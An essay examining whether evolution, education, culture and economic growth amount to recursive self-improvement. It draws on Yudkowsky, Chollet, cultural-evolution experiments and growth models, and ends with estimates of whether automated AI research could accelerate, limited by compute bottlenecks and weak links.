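There is no agreed definition of evolution's "mechanism". If it includes the accuracy of copying, then every gene for repairing DNA is part of it, and any mutation in such a gene changes the mechanism slightly. If it includes only the basic cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, then even the evolution of sex didn't change it, because sexual organisms still go through that cycle. Yudkowsky's conclusion about evolution requires a definition between these two, under which the mechanism does change, but very rarely.

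### Why selection cannot favour distant benefits

Yudkowsky also suggested why they are rare. A change to the mechanism might bring an enormous benefit after a thousand generations, but selection acts on it in every generation until then. Suppose a gene would eventually double the speed of evolution but meanwhile leaves its carriers with 1% fewer offspring. If half the population has it at first, then after 1,000 generations non-carriers outnumber carriers by about 23,000 to one. In a population of 10,000, the gene has almost certainly disappeared.

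Any improvement to evolution must therefore also help the organisms that carry it almost at once, "in, say, the next two generations" in Yudkowsky's phrase. This is why biologists cannot explain the origin of sex by saying that it speeds up evolution. One candidate explanation is that sex helps protect offspring from parasites, which adapt to the common combinations of genes in their hosts. A parent that shuffles its genes has children that the parents' parasites are less well equipped to infect, which is an advantage in the next generation.

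A commenter on *Life's Story Continues* was more optimistic about the same example, arguing that selection can favour faster evolution if it helps each generation stay ahead of its parasites, since "long term benefits are often short term benefits writ large". This is right when the long-term and short-term benefits coincide, but nothing ensures that they will.

### Can evolution improve its ability to evolve?

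Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful new variants its evolvability. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued in a 1996 article, *Complex adaptations and the evolution of evolvability*, that evolvability depends on how genes affect the body, and that this relation can evolve. If the same genes shape an animal's front and back legs, a mutation that makes the front legs work better as wings may ruin the back ones. Separate genes would let selection improve each pair without harming the other. Mutation rates can also vary. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed to cone snails, whose venom genes mutate unusually fast, and suggested that many such cases could have gone unnoticed.

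Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that selection can favour a way of developing that later produces useful variants, even though it cannot reward variants that do not yet exist. They compared evolution with machine learning. A neural network trained on some photographs of birds can recognise birds in new ones, although nobody rewarded it for doing so, because the old and new photographs have patterns in common. Similarly, if a lineage has lived in a series of habitats that each favoured a different leg length, but always the same length in front and behind, selection may favour a way of developing that links the lengths of the front and back legs. A single mutation can then lengthen all four legs in the next habitat, which would otherwise take two separate mutations.

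*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) applies the same idea to rugged fitness landscapes, in which a population can get stuck because every small change reduces fitness. On this account, evolution needs no foresight. Selection acted on immediate benefits, which carry over only as far as the future resembles the past.

The biology is still disputed. *Evolvability is a Selectable Trait* (2004) argues that selection can act on evolvability. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) reports that it remains unclear whether evolvability evolves at all, and that those who think it does disagree about whether this results from natural selection or is a by-product of something else.

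If evolvability does evolve, Yudkowsky could still count the result as a better slope, since the nearby options have improved. But those options now depend on a developmental system that evolution produced, and this system determines what every later mutation does. If shuffling genes is part of the mechanism, it is hard to see why the system that turns genes into bodies is not. The answer to the level test would then be a matter of degree, with sex as a large and sudden change among many small ones.

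### Brains that choose mates

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, argued that recursion was nothing new because brains had been helping to make brains for millions of years. In many species, animals use their brains to choose their mates. If females prefer clever males, the brains of one generation affect the genes for the brains of the next. Tyler also cited the Baldwin effect, in which animals first survive by learning a behaviour and selection then favours genes that make it easier to learn.

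Yudkowsky called the claim about sexual selection silly and replied with a story in which Jane Cavewoman falls in love with Johnny Caveman because she foresees that his slightly mutated visual cortex, useless in itself, will make further useful mutations possible. Nobody has ever chosen a partner for that kind of reason. Yudkowsky argued that mate choice only strengthens selection for certain characteristics, and often makes evolution worse by favouring characteristics that have little to do with survival.

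This shows that mate choice gives evolution no foresight, but the level test does not require foresight. Yudkowsky accepted sex, which had no foresight either. If evolved brains now help decide who reproduces, a product of evolution has changed the selection step of the cycle. Another commenter gave a better reply: a prehistoric woman could choose only among the men available and could not use her insight to design a better one. Her brain affected selection but not the supply of variants. A commenter on Tyler's side conceded much the same, describing the past as intelligent selection and the coming change as intelligent design.

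### Evolution inside a sealed computer

Now suppose a programmer writes an evolutionary simulation that contains its own scoring rule. The genomes describe chess players, the winners of each round reproduce, and a formula generates the "random" mutations. The computer is sealed off from outside input before the first game.

The chess program's genomes gain information in the same sense as the mice's genomes. Good chess genes become far more common than chance would make them, and an expert could infer something about the rules of chess by studying them. But the rules were in the program from the start, so the information has only moved from one part of the computer to another. The program as a whole gains almost no Kolmogorov complexity, as in the simulated tournament Yudkowsky imagined. The mice's genomes, by contrast, gained information about rocks and owls that no amount of computation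 on the original genomes could have produced.

The simulation therefore meets Mahoney's first condition. It also meets the second if the improver is the whole program, since the program contains the goal and plays the games. But it fails the level test because no chess player changes the tournament.

| Process | Does it pass the external-information test? | Does it pass the level test? |
|---|---|---|
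| Natural evolution, most of the time | No | No, unless small changes in evolvability count |
| Natural evolution, when sex arose | No | Yes |
| Sealed simulation with a fixed cycle | Yes, if the improver is the whole program | No |
| Sealed simulation with evolving mutation rates | Yes, if the improver is the whole program | Yes, to a small extent |

One could argue that natural evolution is self-improvement by treating all living things as a single system. That system would include the predators, parasites and rivals that do much of the selecting, but the volcanic rock and the climate, which also affect selection, would still be outside it.

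Nature also differs from the simulation in that the standard a species has to meet keeps changing as its competitors evolve. The chess players face better opponents over time too, but the rules of the game never change. A reader of Yudkowsky's posts objected that the whole ecosystem does the selecting in nature, and suggested that artificial-life programs such as Tierra peter out because their environments are too simple.

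A programmer can also reward evolvability directly, which natural selection cannot do. *Quality Evolvability ES* describes a simulated evolution that scores individuals on whether their possible offspring are both varied and successful. Other evolutionary programs give each candidate its own mutation rate, which its offspring inherit with small changes. Candidates whose rate suits the problem tend to have better offspring, so useful rates spread along with useful designs. Such a program would pass both tests if it ran on a sealed computer with its own scoring rule, although it can change only how far each mutation goes, not the rest of its method.

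## Do education and culture make humanity self-improving?

People teach each other what they have learned, so human abilities can grow for centuries while human genes hardly change. Mahoney nevertheless put education, language and culture on his list of processes that are not RSI. His classification is easy to defend for a single pupil, but whether it holds for humanity as a whole depends on what counts as the "self".

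### Lessons, self-study and practice

Suppose a girl is learning long division at school. Her teacher sets the goal, shows her a method that other people invented, and marks her answers. Because all of this comes from outside her, she meets neither of Mahoney's conditions.

A good lesson can also teach the student the verifier. If the girl works out that 1,000 divided by 7 is 142 with 6 left over, she can multiply 142 by 7, add 6 and see whether she gets 1,000. Once she knows this check, she can invent her own exercises, mark them and get quicker without further help. If we start counting after the lesson, her practice meets both conditions. She could not do the same with French pronunciation, because beginners often can't hear their own mistakes.

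In self-study, an author takes the place of the teacher. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is an extreme case. As a teenager he studied a book that listed about 5,000 results, mostly with little or no proof, and he then spent years deriving thousands more, largely alone. Much of that work would meet the first condition if we count the process as starting after he had read the book. But he was less reliable at checking results than at coming up with them. When he wrote to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge, Hardy found that some of his claims about prime numbers were false.

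Psychologists use the term "deliberate practice" for exercises that target a particular weakness and give quick feedback. In Anders Ericsson and colleagues' original 1993 account, a teacher designs the exercises, so part of the goal still comes from outside the learner.

Practice with physical objects gives a learner outside information, even without a teacher. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had some participants make eight paper planes each on their own. On average, the eighth plane flew 1.38 metres further than the first. With every throw, the participants learned something about how air acts on folded paper. Solitary practice meets the first condition only where the learner can check an answer by thought alone, as in long division.

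### How people improve tools they don't understand

Cumulative culture requires people to copy each other well enough to keep what works, to change it now and then, and to prefer the successful versions. This selective copying can be enough even when people have no accurate idea why a version succeeds, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work on culture.

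A famous example is manioc, a root that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide compounds. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people prepare it safely without knowing why several of the steps matter. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts the example but points out a weakness in learning this way. If the usual materials run out or the environment changes, someone who knows only the steps can't tell which ones to adapt.

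Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in Lille, in an experiment that came out in 2019:

1. A wheel rolls down a sloping track one metre long. It has four spokes, and each carries a weight that can sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements.
2. A student gets five attempts to make the wheel faster by moving the weights.
3. The next student sees the last two arrangements and their speeds, then makes five more attempts. Each chain has five students.
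4. After the attempts, each student looks at ten pairs of wheels and predicts which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The wheel picks up speed more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is off-centre in the right direction.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so after 25 attempts the chains had closed more than two thirds of the gap between the first student's average and the maximum. The students' predictions did not improve, with an average score of about 4.5 out of 10 for both the first and fifth students.

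In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels got faster at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying the wheels that would have revealed it.

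*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster, but the researchers thought the original test of understanding was flawed, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. Scores on that test were unrelated to wheel speed. The researchers also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. The fifth generation's theories were worse, perhaps because those participants knew that nobody would read them.

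A third team, in Lyon, had already concluded that the ability to reason about physical objects mattered in this task. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reaches a similar conclusion from a basket-making experiment, in which teaching was useful but not essential. Someone who finds a simple discarded tool can sometimes work out how it was made. "Without understanding" is therefore too strong for the wheel experiments, although the students clearly did not need a complete theory.

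Mahoney's second condition does not require one either. The students knew the goal was speed and could see from the timer whether they were getting closer. They fail the first condition because the timings came from a real wheel. Even this failure depends on what they knew at the start. A physicist with exact measurements of the wheel and track could have calculated a good arrangement at a desk, and so would have learned much less from the timings than the students did.

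### Group size and the lost tools of Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians later stopped making some of their tools, including bone tools. In 2004, Henrich proposed that this happened because too few people were left to learn from one another.

In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. The most common result falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, and β measures how widely. The expected difference between the best new copy and the old best is then

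change per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The logarithm appears because a larger group has more chances of producing a lucky copy that surpasses the original. The 0.577 comes from the assumed distribution of copying errors. If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of about 616 people keeps its skill level constant. A group of 6,000 gains about 2.3 units of skill per generation, and a group of 60 loses about 2.3.

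If this is right, culture can increase its own rate of improvement, because better ways of getting food support more people, who then preserve and improve more skills. The process could also reverse. But critics have questioned the model's assumptions and the evidence from Tasmania. As Fay and colleagues report, a later review of the archaeology noted that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools while making more complex things, such as canoes, clothes and stone tools. An analysis of other hunter-gatherer societies did not find the predicted effect of population size.

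Experiments have not settled the question. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment in which Derex's team put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried 15 times to draw one in a computer game. The team reported that tools were more likely to improve in larger groups. Yong's *United We Improve* (2013) presented this and an independent experiment as support for the idea that larger groups are better at maintaining complex culture.

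Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the arrowhead and net data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the right level of analysis depends on the question. The level matters because a large group's best member can outperform a small group's best member even if its average member does no better.

In many of these experiments, people could choose to look only at the most successful examples. Fay and colleagues removed that choice in an experiment with 543 participants. Apart from those who worked alone, each participant made one plane after seeing one, two or four from the previous generation, and everyone had the same amount of time per plane. In the chains where people saw one plane, the eighth generation's planes flew 1.21 metres further than the first's. The chains where people saw two or four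 showed no reliable improvement, even though their first-generation planes were more varied and the best of them were better than the best in the one-plane chains.

People in every condition tended to copy the planes that flew furthest, but they copied less accurately when they had more planes to look at. Fay and colleagues suggest that the extra planes overloaded their working memory, which holds only about four items. In Henrich's terms, α seems to have grown along with N. A large population probably helps only if its members can find the best examples and study them closely.

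### The boundary test

When a child learns the word "fire", she gains information from outside herself, but humanity gains nothing new because the word was already in the language. The boundary test is to decide which unit counts as the "self": an individual, a group, a species or a whole economy. If the unit is all of humanity, a lesson is more like a computer copying a file from one disk to another, and the difference Mahoney notes between teachers' and students' goals is a conflict inside the system.

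Some researchers do treat societies this way. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes a society as a collective brain whose inventiveness depends on three factors, which are its size and connections, how accurately people copy each other, and how much their ideas and practices vary. Each factor can also do harm, and the paper-plane chains suggest that this is true of size.

Even when humanity is treated as a single system, it gets some information from outside, because people learn from nature. In the 1850s, the physician John Snow compared London houses that bought water from two companies. During a cholera epidemic, there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the company that drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by its rival, which drew cleaner water from upstream. Nobody could have computed those figures from what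 humanity knew before the epidemic.

Yudkowsky argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human civilisation taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", because "we didn't learn from aliens". The reply was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. He is right that humanity had no outside teachers, but the comparison leaves out what people had to learn by investigating the world. A program that plays itself at Go already has the rules that decide who wins, whereas John Snow had to find out which water was killing people in a cholera outbreak.

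One could move the boundary again to include the Thames and its bacteria, and keep extending it until it contains the whole universe. The universe meets the first condition because it has no surroundings to learn from, but it fails the second because it has no goal.

Humanity also has trouble with the second condition. People disagree about what would make humanity better, and no one is in charge of checking whether it has improved. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky sensibly suggests that a group counts as one agent if it looks coherent and goal-directed from outside. A research team with a shared deadline often meets this criterion, but humanity rarely does. It came close in the campaign to eradicate smallpox.

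Yudkowsky also gives an example of how much a group can lose through poor coordination. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, but thousands of brains that communicate by typing are not equivalent to one brain thousands of times larger.

### Does culture change how people think?

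Under the level test, humanity's progress is recursive only if it changes the mechanism that produces the progress. In 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished several layers. People make things such as bridges, using knowledge such as physics, which they gained by methods such as controlled experiments. Underneath are the brain's algorithms, which evolution produced. Culture has transformed the upper layers, but Yudkowsky argued that it has left the brain's algorithms roughly unchanged.

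LessWrong's wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls human progress self-improvement but not recursive, predicts that if people never modify their brains, discoveries will eventually require more knowledge than anyone can acquire in a lifetime. Specialisation at least postpones this. No single engineer knows, or needs to know, how to make every part of a modern computer chip. But some discoveries depend on one person combining ideas, and researchers seem to need more and more effort to keep making discoveries at the same rate.

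In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture shapes the mechanisms of thought themselves. She claims that people learn many of these mechanisms from each other, including imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking. In her account, genes supply a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a powerful general capacity to learn. Children use these to build the specialised mechanisms through contact with other people, and the more useful versions spread.

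Reading is the clearest case. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so humans are very unlikely to have evolved genes for it. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported brain scans of 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. Literacy had strengthened responses to writing in part of the left visual cortex and changed how the brain responded to speech. Most of the changes appeared even in those who had learned as adults.

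Learning to read also gives people a way of analysing speech that most would not develop by themselves. José Morais and colleagues found in 1979 that illiterate adults in Portugal could hardly ever remove the first sound from a made-up word or add a new one, while adults from similar backgrounds who had learned to read late in life usually could.

The same case is harder to make for imitation or language. Chollet, whom Yudkowsky was answering in 2017, had observed that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't show how much of the design comes from culture. The visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light, even though light doesn't contain the plans for it. If something is always present in the environment, there is no selection pressure for a brain that can do without it. This is a good objection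 to inferring that culture designed an ability from the fact that the ability depends on culture. It doesn't affect the evidence from reading, because books were not present while the brain was evolving.

When a reader objected in 2008 that learning rewires the brain, Yudkowsky replied that by "constant brains" he meant brains with constant rules for adapting, not constant connections. By that standard, a person who learns to read is like AlphaZero, which improved without changing its learning algorithm. The reader answered that it was premature to assume the brain has such a constant algorithm.

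This is close to Denis's question about whether a program and its data are really different. The brain's learning rules modify a reading circuit as a program modifies its data, but someone studying a textbook uses that circuit as part of the machinery for learning. Another reader in 2008 proposed a practical distinction, that people can copy knowledge from each other but not cognition. Reading is a counterexample, because schools pass on both the skill and the change in the brain that comes with it. Culture therefore changes some of the mechanisms of thought, though there is little evidence that it changes the basic learning rules beneath them.

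Tyler had argued that brains help make brains through mate choice, but he also thought it was a mistake to look only at the brain. People think with notebooks, computers and other people's methods, so he wanted to treat a person and their tools as a single system. Most people can't multiply 4,738 by 9,265 in their heads because they can't keep track of the intermediate results, but they can do it in a few minutes with pencil and paper. If the paper is part of the system, the system's memory has improved enormously since the invention of writing.

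Yudkowsky's usual comparison was with chimpanzees, who would benefit far less from a pencil than humans do. This shows how much a tool's usefulness depends on the brain using it, but Tyler could accept that. A system can improve through its tools while one important part stays fixed. Whether it can keep improving depends on how soon the fixed part starts to limit it.

### Engelbart's plan to improve improvement

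Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, tried to produce this kind of improvement deliberately. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he proposed using computers to help people solve complex problems, including how to build better tools for thinking. His team would use the tools it had built to design the next ones.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) discusses Engelbart as a test case for rapid self-improvement. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and continues until it can take over most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this, though Engelbart never expected to take over anything. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. By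 the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and its members dispersed.

Yudkowsky blamed a lack of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. According to a summary in *seq rerun engelbart insufficiently recursive*, the mouse made people more productive but did not greatly improve their ability to produce further gains. If a new editor cuts writing time by 20%, and writing is a quarter of the work of inventing the next tool, that tool arrives only 5% sooner. Most of the work is still thinking, testing and persuading people, which the editor hardly affects.

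Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart's team would have done much better even if they could have travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software.

The two explanations are compatible, and Hanson's also affects where to draw the boundary. The small improvements were external information for Engelbart's team, but they came from within the computer industry. One reader of Hanson's posts argued that Engelbart's idea had succeeded at the scale of the industry, since engineers need today's processors to lay out the billions of transistors on the next ones. The industry has kept improving its own tools since 1968, even though Engelbart's team did not take off.

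### Chollet's claim that civilisation already does it

François Chollet, creator of the AI programming library Keras, made the broadest version of this argument in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that people's problem-solving ability lies mainly in their civilisation's shared tools and knowledge, which it has long been improving. He concluded that the "recursive loop" is already running and that better brains would not change it qualitatively. Yudkowsky quoted most of the essay's main points to answer them.

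Chollet thought self-improving loops were everywhere. Better manufacturing robots help make better robots, larger empires can raise larger armies, and richer investors have more to invest. In his view, none of them leads to runaway growth, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks or counteract the growth. He described the resulting progress, including in science, as roughly linear.

Yudkowsky agreed that civilisation improves itself if "self-improvement" covers every positive feedback loop. By that definition, a nuclear weapon also improves itself, because each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. The weapon is dangerous because its loop runs much faster than people can react. Yudkowsky used the phrase "precedented, therefore harmless" for the mistake of treating a fast loop as safe because slower ones are familiar.

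Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to use ordinary computers for their experiments, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. That number is invented, but a 50-fold speedup would still be dramatic, and Chollet's claim requires the factor to be close to one.

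The two disagreed less about the pace of progress than it seemed. Yudkowsky thought the growth of world economic output plainly refuted the claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially. But he broadly accepted that science had not been speeding up in recent decades. He blamed human institutions for this, and did not expect them to hamper a single unified agent in the same way.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules of Go and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. It shows that Chollet was wrong to claim, as a general rule, that no individual mind could outdo the civilisation that produced it. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can use the rules to check perfectly who won, with very little computation. Yudkowsky saw no sharp division between learning Go and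 learning to do science. He accepted that any learner needs some experience of the world, but denied that it must need a great deal.

The amount of evidence needed probably varies by problem. If John Snow had thought 1,000 times faster, he would still have had to wait for people to catch cholera, though he might have seen the pattern after fewer deaths.

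## Is economic growth a form of recursive self-improvement?

Economic growth seems to reinforce itself, because people invest part of what they produce in producing more. In the message that Denis quoted, Mahoney still excluded it from recursive self-improvement because an economy's "goal" of complex organisation is not its members' goal of making money.

### Does the difference in goals matter?

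Mahoney's description fits a market well. A baker buys a faster oven to earn more, not to make the economy more complex. But an economy can grow by the same process whether or not its members share a goal. Suppose a family lives alone on an island and fishes with nets. Better nets let the family catch the same number of fish in less time, and it uses the time saved to improve the nets further. The family knows its goal, which is to catch more fish per hour, and can check its progress by counting. Its economy therefore meets Mahoney's second condition, yet it grows in the same way as an economy of strangers.

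Companies fall somewhere in between. A company can aim at profit and employ accountants to measure it, even if most of its staff care more about their salaries. Cunningham and colleagues use the same model for countries and companies, so "economic output" can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue.

The family still fails the first condition. It learns which knots hold and where the fish are by going to sea, and could not have learned this by thought alone. Larger economies likewise depend on experiments, measurements and geological surveys. Growth therefore does fail the external-information test, but Mahoney gave the weaker of the two reasons.

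### The growth equation

Economists describe the loop between technology and research with an equation that goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. For an economy, this is how much people can produce with a given amount of labour and machinery. For AI, it can be how much work a program does with a given amount of computing.
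- **R** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers double the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, they raise it by only 41%, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then once technology has doubled, the same effort produces half the growth rate.
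- **c** is a constant that sets the overall pace.

First suppose that research effort grows only with the population. Technology can then grow at a steady rate only if the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which happens when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ/β is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

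Now suppose that research effort grows with technology itself. If AI systems do all the research and a new version needs half as much computing, the same computers can run twice as many copies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, accordingly writes the amount of AI labour as the amount of computing multiplied by A. With a fixed stock of computers, R = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

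growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β).

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with progress accelerating when r is above 1.

Small differences in r have large effects. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

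| Doubling of A | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 14.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 18.2 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| 4th | 22.4 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| 5th | 27.6 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 78.0 | 12.0 | 3.4 |

With an r of 0.7, the system keeps improving itself forever, but each doubling takes longer. With an r of 1, growth is exponential. With an r of 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 93 months. In the definitions Cunningham collected, this is a "Type II" growth explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. No real system can do that, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 because computing has physical limits.

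### The feedback test

The equation suggests another way to draw the line. Under the feedback test, a process counts as recursive self-improvement if each gain makes the next come faster, wherever the information comes from. An economy and a self-improving AI are then cases of the same process that differ in how strongly technology feeds back into research.

Let f be the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1%. If effort depends only on population, f is 0. If AI does all the research and better software simply runs more copies, f is 1. In general R = kA^f, and the same algebra as before shows that progress accelerates when

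r × f > 1.

Today's economies have an f above 0. Better technology makes countries richer, so they can pay for more research, and it gives researchers better tools. But a 1% improvement in technology does not produce 1% more researchers. According to Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. The economy did not pass the feedback test over that period, despite plenty of feedback. Hanson, however, looks further back and divides history into eras of ever faster growth.

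Sustaining steady 2% growth also took more and more effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in agriculture and medicine.

This doesn't show that r is below 1, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that no research loop can accelerate. Chip density doubled roughly 21 times from 1971 to 2014, about once every two years, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. That implies an r of about 5 for chips. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about a third. The chip industry's f was low because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do the work of twice as many engineers, and that is why the industry did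 not explode.

### Estimates of r for AI software

If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, f would be close to 1 and the outcome would depend mainly on r. The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period when both were fairly steady.

Ege Erdil and colleagues did this in 2024 using chess programs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did it in 2025 for several areas of AI software, and Davidson and Tom Houlden followed with an estimate based on computer vision. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covered vision, language models and reinforcement learning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate and compares most of the earlier ones.

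| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

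Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it. Ho and Whitfill concluded that a software-driven explosion was hard to rule out, but also listed serious problems with the data behind their figures.

One problem is how to count research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field. This misses contributors from neighbouring fields and company researchers who don't publish. If the uncounted group grew faster than the counted one, the true r is lower than the estimate.

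Another problem is that AI companies were rapidly buying computers while their researchers were improving the software. Some of the best software ideas bring large gains only when there is a lot of computing power for training. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings fairly small gains when there is little. An estimate that attributes such gains entirely to software will be too high for a future in which the stock of computers stays fixed. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes them too low.

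Chan and colleagues show how much the predicted acceleration depends on these figures. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, and if software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

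It is also unclear what A should measure. All the estimates use some form of efficiency, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and argues that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. Tadepalli objects that treating research effort as a single number assumes enough researchers can make up for any lack of ability. On that assumption, enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If they could not, more intelligent systems might speed up research by more than efficiency figures suggest.

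### Computing power for experiments

In the growth equation, research is something that researchers do by thinking, but AI researchers also need computers to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments.

An AI laboratory that gets ten times as many researchers but no new computers will progress a good deal faster if careful thought can replace many of the experiments. If every idea needs its own large test run, most of the researchers will be waiting for computer time.

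Whitfill and Wu (2025) made this a formal condition in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their model, an explosion requires researchers to be a good enough substitute for computing power, and self-improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their baseline estimate, researchers were a good substitute. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the same limited data suggest that an explosion driven only by software is impossible. More efficient software would not help, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

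Erdil and Matthew Barnett also doubted in 2025 that AI software could take off on a fixed stock of computers, and expected most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work. Nobody has settled how large the experiments must be. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. But small tests can mislead, as a small test of the transformer would have.

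### Weak links

Some parts of a process may be hard to automate at all. Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, sent Mahoney's mailing list six small models of self-improvement, and the last one had a part that the system could not change. Every cycle of work had to pass through both parts. If the fixed part has speed n and the changeable part has speed m, the whole system has speed

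1 / (1/n + 1/m).

If the changeable part and the fixed part both have a speed of 10, the system's speed is 5. Raising the changeable part's speed to 1,000 raises the system's to only 9.9, and it can never reach 10. So self-improvement works well at first and then stops making much difference. Cunningham and colleagues use the same formula for a training process that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. They expect this to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also improve the other algorithm.

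Jones calls such parts weak links. Someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, Jones points out, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth will therefore speed up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the practical conclusion in its title, though Jones also considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will eventually accelerate growth.

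Some historical evidence supports this view of automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, machines' productivity relative to people's more than quadruples in 50 years. The tasks that people still do then account for a growing share of the total cost.

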